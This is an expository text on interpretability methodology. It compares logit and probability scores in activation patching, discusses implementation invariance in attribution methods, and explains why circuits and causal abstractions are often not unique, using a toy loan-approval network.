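### The same choice in patching experiments

In a patching experiment, researchers also have to choose the number they will watch. The previous section described two such experiments on the loan model's hidden unit. They have the same effect on the margin but very different effects on the probability:

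| Applicant | Change to hidden unit | Margin | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 1 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 0.993 → 0.731 | stays approve |
| Savings only | 0 → 1 | −1 → 3 | 0.269 → 0.953 | reject → approve |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logits are a more natural unit than probabilities for measuring a component's effect. The parts of a language model add their outputs to a running total, and the logits are an almost linear function of that total. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but its effect on a probability depends on what the other components have already contributed. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

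Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of score can change a conclusion about where a model does something. They studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They ran the model on a sentence about a different landmark, such as the Colosseum, and replaced its MLP outputs with those from the Eiffel Tower run, five layers at a time. They then measured how much this restored the answer "Paris".

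An earlier study had proposed that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject's name. To test this, Zhang and Nanda added up the recovery over all layers at that token and divided it by the corresponding sum for the middle tokens of the name. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer, and 1.22 when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The proposal looks well supported by the first ratio and barely supported by the second. When they disrupted the name with random noise instead of replacing it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so recovery was greater at the last token when measured by probability, but greater at the middle tokens when measured by logit difference.

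Zhang and Nanda also argue that probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. Their example is a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads (units within the attention layers) that push the model away from "Mary".

In Zhang and Nanda's altered sentence, the probability of "Mary" averaged only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of 0.027 or more. One harmful head lowered the probability by 0.022, so they would have missed it. With three unrelated names in the sentence, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.0005, and they could detect neither harmful head from it. They could still detect both from the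 logit difference, which has no lower limit.

Some measurements based on logits still miss such heads. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method for attributing single logits to components, and reports that the method misses these heads because it stops at the logits. One possible reason is that a single logit does not reflect a component's effect on the rival answers.

### Graded effects and flipped answers

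A researcher can also ignore both kinds of score and count how often a patch changes the model's answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) changed the activity of one MLP layer along a single direction on the task with Mary and John. This reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases.

These figures are compatible. The right name normally leads by about 3.5 logits, which means odds of 33 to 1. Cutting that lead by 46.7% leaves about 1.9, or odds between 6 and 7 to 1, so the model still favors the right name. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components usually contribute to an answer. Three components with an effect of this size would together reliably change the answer, but counting flips would make each one look unimportant.

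The argument is sound, but in this example the graded measure made an artefact look like a substantial part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was an illusion, because the patch worked by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Patching the whole layer increased the logit difference by 8%, which slightly helped the right answer, and flipped no answers.

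### What circuit studies use now

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit differences in 2023, and the practice has spread. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the logit difference the canonical measure for tasks like the one with Mary and John, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) says it is often used in circuit analysis. Researchers have also adapted it for questions with more than two answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of the nine other confidence levels. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) compare the correct option's logit in a multiple-choice question with the average of all four, because a component can help the correct option by lowering the others.

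Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can rise either because the right answer becomes more likely or because the wrong one becomes less likely. In the altered run, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a recovery.

Some recent studies report additional numbers that would show this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports each answer's log probability separately. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports both a graded logit difference and a count of flipped answers. It counts a flip only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

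Some papers still use probabilities. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies models that have learned conflicting facts, measures the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. *Failure by Interference* (2025) uses probabilities to select the components of a circuit and a logit to judge how well the circuit performs. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the convention is to use logit differences when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and probability differences for other tasks. That study also tried Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the model's probabilities before and after a change, but the divergence became infinite when the computer rounded some very small probabilities to zero.

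The choice doesn't always matter. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested the faster method of estimating patching effects from gradients. The average relative error was 38.9% for logit differences and 40.9% for probabilities, so changing the score would hardly make the estimates more reliable. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that two very different measures picked out almost the same components in an 8-billion-parameter model, but neither measure was a logit difference.

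Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, because each takes little extra computation once the model has run. If the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### The case for probabilities

The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Lerma and Lucas show that the gradient of this probability therefore captures a feature's whole effect on the loss for that example, while the gradient of the correct answer's logit leaves out the feature's effect through the other logits. On this view, probabilities are the output that training shapes, and logits are only a step in computing them.

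Probabilities also describe how a model that samples its answers will behave. If the bank samples its decisions from the model's probabilities, raising an applicant's margin from 1 to 5 removes nearly all the risk of rejection, while raising it another 4 points makes almost no difference. An explanation of the margin would weight both increases equally, which would mislead an applicant who wanted to know which changes were worth making.

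A logit difference can also mislead because it covers only the options being compared. A language model may strongly prefer "Mary" to "John" and still be about to write "the". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, mentions this kind of concern. It reports probabilities because they compare the answer tokens with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. It also reports logits because they reveal components that demote an answer.

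The main technical objection to explaining the probability is that it hardly responds to small changes in the input once it is close to 1. For the loan applicant with both income and savings, the gradients of the margin are 6 and 4, but those of the approval probability are only 0.040 and 0.027. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but accept that Grad-CAM may work better with logits for this reason. Integrated gradients are less affected, because they also include gradients from points where the probability is closer to 0.5.

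*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's predictions to its training documents, shows that the gradient of the log-probability also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. The paper instead uses the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient with respect to the logits does not vanish. In the two-option loan model, the log-odds equal the margin.

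Experiments on image classifiers have not settled which score to explain. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contained a hidden trigger, so they knew which pixels a good heatmap should highlight. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better on probabilities, while integrated gradients and similar methods did better on logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

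*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found the opposite for its variant of integrated gradients, which scored worse on logits in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. It used a different benchmark, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give no general reason to prefer either output.

The good results that Yang and colleagues obtained with single logits are surprising given the shift argument. Heimersheim and Nanda call the single logit somewhat unprincipled but also say that it tends to work in practice. Apparently the shifts in many trained networks are small enough to do little harm. But the usual training loss doesn't keep them small, and someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't tell from its predictions whether the shifts are small.

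## Whether an explanation should ignore implementation

The argument for explaining probabilities instead of logits relied on implementation invariance. Under this axiom, an attribution can depend on the input, the baseline and the function the model computes, but not on how the model computes that function.

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for the axiom. One is that attribution ordinarily means assigning blame or credit for an output to the inputs, and such an assignment doesn't refer to the model's implementation. If the bank rewrites its loan software and every applicant's margin stays the same, an applicant who was told that income contributed 4 points should still be told the same figure.

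The other reason is that a network often has more weights than it needs, so different sets of weights can produce the same function. The random starting weights can affect which set training ends at, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) goes further and says that "any explanation" should depend only on the input and the function. Taken literally, that would rule out explanations of mechanisms. Sundararajan and colleagues made a narrower claim about attributions and acknowledged that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

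### Why gradients obey the axiom and DeepLIFT does not

A gradient depends only on the function a network computes, not on its wiring. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network and multiplying the rates of change of successive steps, but the chain rule guarantees the same result whatever the intermediate steps are. Integrated gradients only add up gradients, so they satisfy the axiom too. SHAP satisfies it because it uses only the model's outputs.

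DeepLIFT, another attribution method, uses differences instead of gradients. It runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's value as a reference. As *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) describes, it then works backwards using ratios, such as the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. These changes can be large enough to span flat regions where the gradient is zero.

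Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network as "relevance", keeping the total the same at every layer. Sarpong and Commey point out that both methods, like integrated gradients, satisfy a form of completeness, and that they differ from integrated gradients only in how they distribute the total.

Ratios of differences have no general chain rule. They do multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel. (The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues print to illustrate the failure is in fact an equality in that case.) The trouble starts when several inputs feed the same unit, as in the two networks in their appendix:

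f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks return the same output for every input. If x1 is at least 1, both outer ReLUs receive x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2). If x1 is less than 1, neither outer ReLU receives a positive number, so both networks return 0.

When the input changes from the baseline (0,0) to (3,1), the output of both f and g rises from 0 to 1. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. x1 contributes 3 to the input change and x2 contributes −1, and DeepLIFT halves these to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and DeepLIFT leaves the contributions at 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

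| Method | x1 in f | x2 in f | x1 in g | x2 in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

The credit DeepLIFT assigns to each input depends on where the network subtracts the 1. In f, the outer unit subtracts it after the two inputs are combined, which shrinks the credit to both. In g, x1's own unit subtracts it, which shrinks only the credit to x1.

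With LRP the effect can be much larger. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used an image classifier in which some regions of the image had no connection to the output in question. It inserted a layer with two extra neurons whose contributions cancelled, so the function stayed the same. But one common version of LRP passes relevance only to neurons that contribute positively, so it passed relevance through one of the new neurons and not the one that cancelled it. As a result, almost all the relevance went to the disconnected regions. That is a mistake if the explanation is supposed to show what influenced the score, and the axiom rightly excludes it.

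### Two networks for the same loan

The axiom also excludes information that some people need. Call the original loan model network A:

z = −1 + 2·x1 + 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B is

z = −5 + 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

For any number t, ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t). Applying this identity to network A with t = x1 + x2 − 1 produces network B, so the two networks give the same output for all real inputs.

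A gives a bonus to applicants who have both income and savings. B starts at −5, adds 6 for income and 4 for savings, and adds 4 for applicants who have neither. Their hidden units are active for different applicants.

| Applicant (x1, x2) | Margin in both | A's hidden unit | A's margin with the unit off | B's hidden unit | B's margin with the unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
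| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

For the applicant with both income and savings, setting the hidden unit to zero lowers A's margin to 1 but doesn't change B's. If the experimenter instead copies the unit's value from the applicant at (0,0), A's margin again falls to 1, but B's rises to 9.

Integrated gradients give B the same attributions as A, 4 points for income and 2 for savings, as the axiom requires. No method that obeys the axiom can tell the two networks apart.

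This is a merit for the applicant, since A and B treat every possible applicant identically. But it is a defect for an engineer who wants to stop the model from rewarding the combination of income and savings. Switching off the hidden unit removes that reward in A, while in B it leaves the reward in place and lowers the score of the applicant with neither by 4 points.

Methods that obey the axiom can still detect that two inputs interact. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply integrated gradients twice to measure how much one feature affects another's attribution. In the loan model, each feature accounts for about 0.69 points of the other's attribution. This figure is the same for A and B because they compute the same function, even though the interaction is produced in a different part of each network.

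A method that breaks the axiom isn't necessarily a better guide to the mechanism. DeepLIFT also gives income 4 and savings 2 in both A and B, so it misses the difference between them even though it separates f from g. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested a range of methods that pass scores backwards through image networks. They found that for every method except DeepLIFT, including LRP, the explanations did not depend on the weights of the later layers. LRP's scores can therefore change when a rewiring leaves the output the same, yet fail to reflect much of the computation that produces that output.

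### Changes that a mechanistic explanation can ignore

Even an explanation of the mechanism should ignore some differences between networks. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the computation the same. So does doubling the weights and the constant that feed A's hidden unit and halving the weight on its output. The unit's value for the applicant at (1,1) rises from 1 to 2, but the unit still adds 4 points, and switching it off still lowers the margin to 1. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list swapping neurons and rescaling weights among the simple reasons why nobody can recover a network's weights from its behaviour.

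The freedom is much wider in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyse. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W1 to get the hidden activity, then by a matrix W2 to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the Qs cancel, but can make the hidden activity look completely different. Braun and colleagues took a task that links items to places in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solve it perfectly, but with hidden representations of the items that form the shape of an elephant.

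A researcher who found the elephant would learn nothing about the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues also show that this can't happen when the weights are set so that small random errors in them do as little damage as possible, because the similarities between hidden representations then have to reflect the task. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data requires this. How arbitrary a real network's representations are therefore depends partly on whether its training favours weights that tolerate errors. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines the same question for nonlinear networks.

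Changes of this sort can also mislead people who study one neuron at a time. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron while each computation keeps its own set of directions in the overall activity. The paper finds that language models process syntax and meaning in separate sets of directions, although the same neurons take part in both. A neuron-by-neuron account would wrongly describe the two as mixed.

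Network B is not a renumbered or rescaled A, because its hidden unit is active for a different applicant. But the two units are closely related:

B's unit = A's unit − x1 − x2 + 1

One can translate network A into network B by considering the hidden unit together with the inputs that bypass it, but not by considering the unit alone. So whether A and B have the same mechanism depends on how much of the network one counts as a single part. An engineer who plans to switch off the unit has to treat the two networks as different.

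### Addition on a clock face

Researchers disagree about the same question in networks that nobody built by hand. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1). The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle. Earlier researchers had found a network that then added the two numbers' angles, as the hand of a clock does. Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average falls in. Adding angles requires multiplication, but the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily.

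For a single circle, the logits that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle for a step of 1, or 30° on a 12-hour clock. Take 10 + 3 and 0 + 1, which both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 0 + 1, because the average of two points far apart on the circle lies near the centre. Both algorithms still choose the right answer, since the extra factor shrinks the logits of all the candidates equally. The pizza algorithm fails only if the numbers are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7, whose average is the centre itself.

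Real networks reduce this weakness by combining several circles. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

The clock and pizza algorithms therefore agree on decisions but not on scores. If the output is the logits, they are not functionally equivalent, so a method can give them different attributions without breaking the axiom. They differ more in this respect than networks A and B do.

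McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare the two versions to programs that search a network of links in the same order, one storing its place in a linked list and the other in a queue. The shared algorithm approximates the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together leave one.

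In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then re-examined two trained networks, one of each kind, that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

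That is strong evidence against the original description of the clock networks, but it doesn't make the two kinds of network identical. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each of the two numbers being added. The similarity was 99% in their typical pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Part of the disagreement is about which differences are large enough to count as a change of algorithm. Predicting which sums a network will compute with the least confidence requires knowing how its confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers, and "it approximates the Chinese remainder theorem" is too coarse a description for that.

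### A test for shared interpretations

Comparisons like these usually require reverse-engineering both networks first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two models without doing so. In the paper, an interpretation is an account of the algorithm a model uses, and an implementation is any model that fits the account. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

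Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from samples:

1. Make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation converts the internal activity of one model into that of another.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variants than to the other model.
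4. Repeat with new variants.

If the models share an interpretation, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the model is always closer to its own variant.

In the clearest test, Sun and Toneva knew which program each network came from. They wrote six programs to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva turned each program into 100 networks of different shapes and sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

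Sun and Toneva then compared models from two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

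Their last experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, but clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. This is suggestive, but they had no known answer to check it against.

If the test proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that shares its interpretation. The score doesn't identify that interpretation, and it depends on which alterations count as harmless and which activity the researcher compares. For example, no linear transformation converts the activity of network A's hidden units into that of network B's, unless the comparison also includes the inputs that bypass those units, in which case one does, apart from a constant. Sun and Toneva accept this dependence, arguing that interpretations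 have to be relative to a level of detail because a definition that ignores the level gives absurd results.

### The same picture from different networks

All these comparisons apply to models whose training is finished. But developers often keep training a model after its release, and two networks that computed the same function before this training can compute different functions after it.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same shape from random weights to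 draw the same skull, and the two pictures were effectively identical.

The networks had little in common internally. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it stores one regularity in several pieces and mixes it with others. They also checked whether a rotation would reveal hidden order, as it can when computations are spread across neurons, but the disorder remained along the other directions they examined.

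Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this affects later training. They retrained both kinds of network on only the region around the mouth, to open and then close it, for 30 cycles. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's picture steadily degraded. The advantage disappeared when the new target didn't suit the bred network's organisation. Both networks lost the original picture when they were retrained to paint an X on one side of the skull.

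The open-mouthed targets came from varying a weight in the bred network, which might have made the task easier for that network. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce new targets, and the bred network again forgot less, although not every edit they tried worked equally well. Another experiment comes closer to isolating the implementation. They added spare neurons to the bred networks, with outgoing connections too weak to change the picture. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during retraining.

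These networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that the results extend to large language models. But the results show that when two sets of weights compute the same function, the difference between them is unimportant only as long as nobody changes the weights again. Sundararajan and colleagues left out this condition when they argued from two training runs that the difference is unimportant.

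The same thing happens in the loan networks on a smaller scale. Suppose the bank decides that the applicant with both income and savings should have a margin of 3 instead of 5, and retrains the model on that applicant alone. Assume both networks have a trainable direct weight for savings, which starts at 0 in A. One training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on this applicant's margin. In A, most of the reduction comes from the hidden unit, which is active only for this applicant. B's hidden unit is off, so the whole reduction comes from the constant and the direct weights, which also affect other applicants' margins. After a single step large enough to bring the margin down to 3, A still approves the applicant with income but no savings, with a margin of 0.92, while B now rejects that applicant, with a margin of −0.33.

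## Whether a model has one mechanism to find

Networks A and B compute the same function. The opposite problem arises when a single network fits two accounts of how it works. If both accounts pass every test researchers apply, it is unclear what an explanation of the mechanism explains.

A very simple model can have this problem. Suppose a bank's network copies the income input into two hidden units, u1 and u2, and computes the approval margin as

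z = −1 + 2·max(u1, u2)

Applicants with a steady income get a margin of 1 and everyone else gets −1. One analyst keeps u1, sets u2 to zero, finds that no margin changes, and concludes that u1 is the mechanism. Another does the reverse, gets the same result, and concludes that u2 is the mechanism. Both analysts measured correctly, and their circuits are equally small.

Testing the units one at a time gives an even worse answer. Switching off either u1 or u2 alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that tests of this kind miss causes when several are each sufficient on their own. Switching off both units lowers the margin by 2, but that is a joint effect of the pair. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the quantity estimated by activation patching generally includes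 such interactions as well as the effect that passes through the patched component.

### Listing every explanation

Some networks are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. One group did this for networks trained on Boolean functions, which are yes/no rules such as "both inputs are 1", and compared two search strategies. The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets that part. The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's internal activity for places that could hold the algorithm's variables.

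Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, summarise the result: several circuits, several interpretations and several alignments between algorithm and network can all meet the field's criteria at once. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both faithful and minimal, and the search also turned up explanations for random networks. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

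Network A shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its hidden unit is 1 for the applicant with both income and savings and 0 for the other three. One can read the unit as a check that both are present or as a count of the applicant's assets beyond the first, since all four values fit either reading.

Toy networks might be unusual in this respect, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for the same problem in trained language models. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", but used smaller models and different neurons. The questions took two steps to answer, such as going from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar.

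For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in the values they take when the model answers only the first step. Patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the right one in 28 of 32 cases, where a case is one question in one of three models. Patching 12 random neurons never did. The full group was seldom necessary. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, and for the *Lion King* question the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each reversed the preference.

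The search found these alternatives in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The 11 cases where it found none may have alternatives too, because it covered only subsets of the 12 selected neurons.

### Different settings, different circuits

If many circuits fit, the one a researcher reports may depend on the settings of the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this while asking whether companies could file circuits as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Mahale analysed GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John, and varied seven choices, including the score, how components were disabled and the size of the circuit. Every option came from a published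 implementation.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement of where the behaviour was located and how widely it was spread. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time. Fixing the score, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement to 59%. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and ignoring size in the statement, reduced it to 27%.

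Makou and colleagues conclude that such differences can arise when a search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, changing only whether the words to copy were common or rare. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Their tests did detect a difference in small networks that they had trained to use two separate rules.

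Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Their behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Mahale changed the discovery method, whereas Makou and colleagues kept one method and changed the words. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections out of 32,491, and circuits that small may have captured different parts of a larger mechanism.

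The circuit an analyst finds can change with the examples used, even if the new examples represent the same concept. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees as a remedy. A stable circuit would let two analysts agree, but it might still be only one of several that perform the same task.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives the algorithm-first strategy a formal basis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the causal model's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

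Take the algorithm "set the bonus to 1 if the applicant has both income and savings, and otherwise to 0; the margin is −1 + 2·income + 4·bonus". To test whether network A implements it, match the bonus to A's hidden unit and swap values between applicants:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base applicant who has income but no savings. Both give a margin of 1.
2. Run both on a source applicant who has income and savings. The bonus and the hidden unit are both 1.
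3. Run both on the base applicant again, but with the bonus and the hidden unit set to the source's value. Both now give −1 + 2 + 4 = 5.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of applicants.

Researchers call step 3 an interchange intervention. In symbols, the two sides match if

N(base, h ← h(source)) = A(base, v ← v(source))

where N is the network, A the algorithm, h the hidden unit and v the matching variable. The share of swaps with matching outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. Here it is 100%, since all 16 pairs of applicants match.

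Network B fails the same test. Its hidden unit is 0 for both applicants in the example, so the swap leaves the margin at 1, whereas the algorithm gives 5. B's unit matches a different algorithm, one that makes an allowance for applicants with neither income nor savings.

However, researchers often find that a network spreads a variable over several neurons, so they allow a translation step before the swap. The translation given earlier, from B's hidden layer to A's, recovers the bonus. If an experimenter changes the recovered bonus while holding the two inputs fixed, B's margin becomes −1 + 2·income + 4·bonus, as in A. Network B therefore implements the bonus algorithm as well as the allowance algorithm, and a similar translation shows that A also implements both.

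### Translations that do the computing

That translation used only addition and subtraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
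- every layer has internal states that lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

A roundabout rule for the loan decision shows how such a match comes about. The rule first checks whether income and savings agree, meaning that the applicant has both or neither. If they agree, it approves applicants who have savings. If they don't, it approves applicants who have no savings. This gives the right decision for all four applicants, but network A has no unit for whether income and savings agree.

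The network has a different internal state for each applicant, and each state corresponds to one combination of answers about agreement and savings. To change "they agree" from yes to no for the applicant with both, the translation replaces the network's state with that of the applicant who has only savings. The network then rejects, as the roundabout rule requires. For every other swap, the translation can also look up a state that leads to the required answer, so the rule passes with 100% accuracy.

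A linear translation, which can only add up multiples of the network's values, can't do this. Changing yes to no must turn approval into rejection for the applicant with both, and changing no to yes must do the same for the applicant with income only. But under a linear translation, these two opposite changes move the margin by opposite amounts, so they can't both lower it.

Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks to do the translating. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task like the one with Mary and John, using an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. Flexible translations reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. Linear translations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their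 accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

Sutter and colleagues caught the problem in one case by testing the flexible translation on names that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised how to produce the right answers for particular names. The theorem guarantees only that a matching translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

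### An abstraction that fails on new applicants

An abstraction can fit for the wrong reason even without an elaborate translation. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example that carries over to the loan decision. Suppose the bank's network ignores savings and passes income to a hidden unit that determines the decision. Suppose also that every applicant so far has had both income and savings or neither.

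On one false account, savings set an intermediate variable, which sets the decision. If we match the account's first variable to savings and its intermediate variable to the hidden unit, it correctly predicts the decision for every applicant so far and the effect of setting the hidden unit to 0 or 1. It therefore passes as a causal abstraction. But when a later applicant has income and no savings, the account predicts a rejection and the network approves the application.

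One reader replied that validation on a finite set of inputs can never rule this out, because you can always build a network that fits the account on all of them and departs from it on a new one. The post's author agreed but thought the account was already wrong for the old applicants, since savings never caused an approval. Another reader suggested adding the condition "valid only when income equals savings". The author replied that this would make the account's predictions correct without making it a good explanation of the mechanism. With the condition, the bank would at least know when to stop relying on the account.

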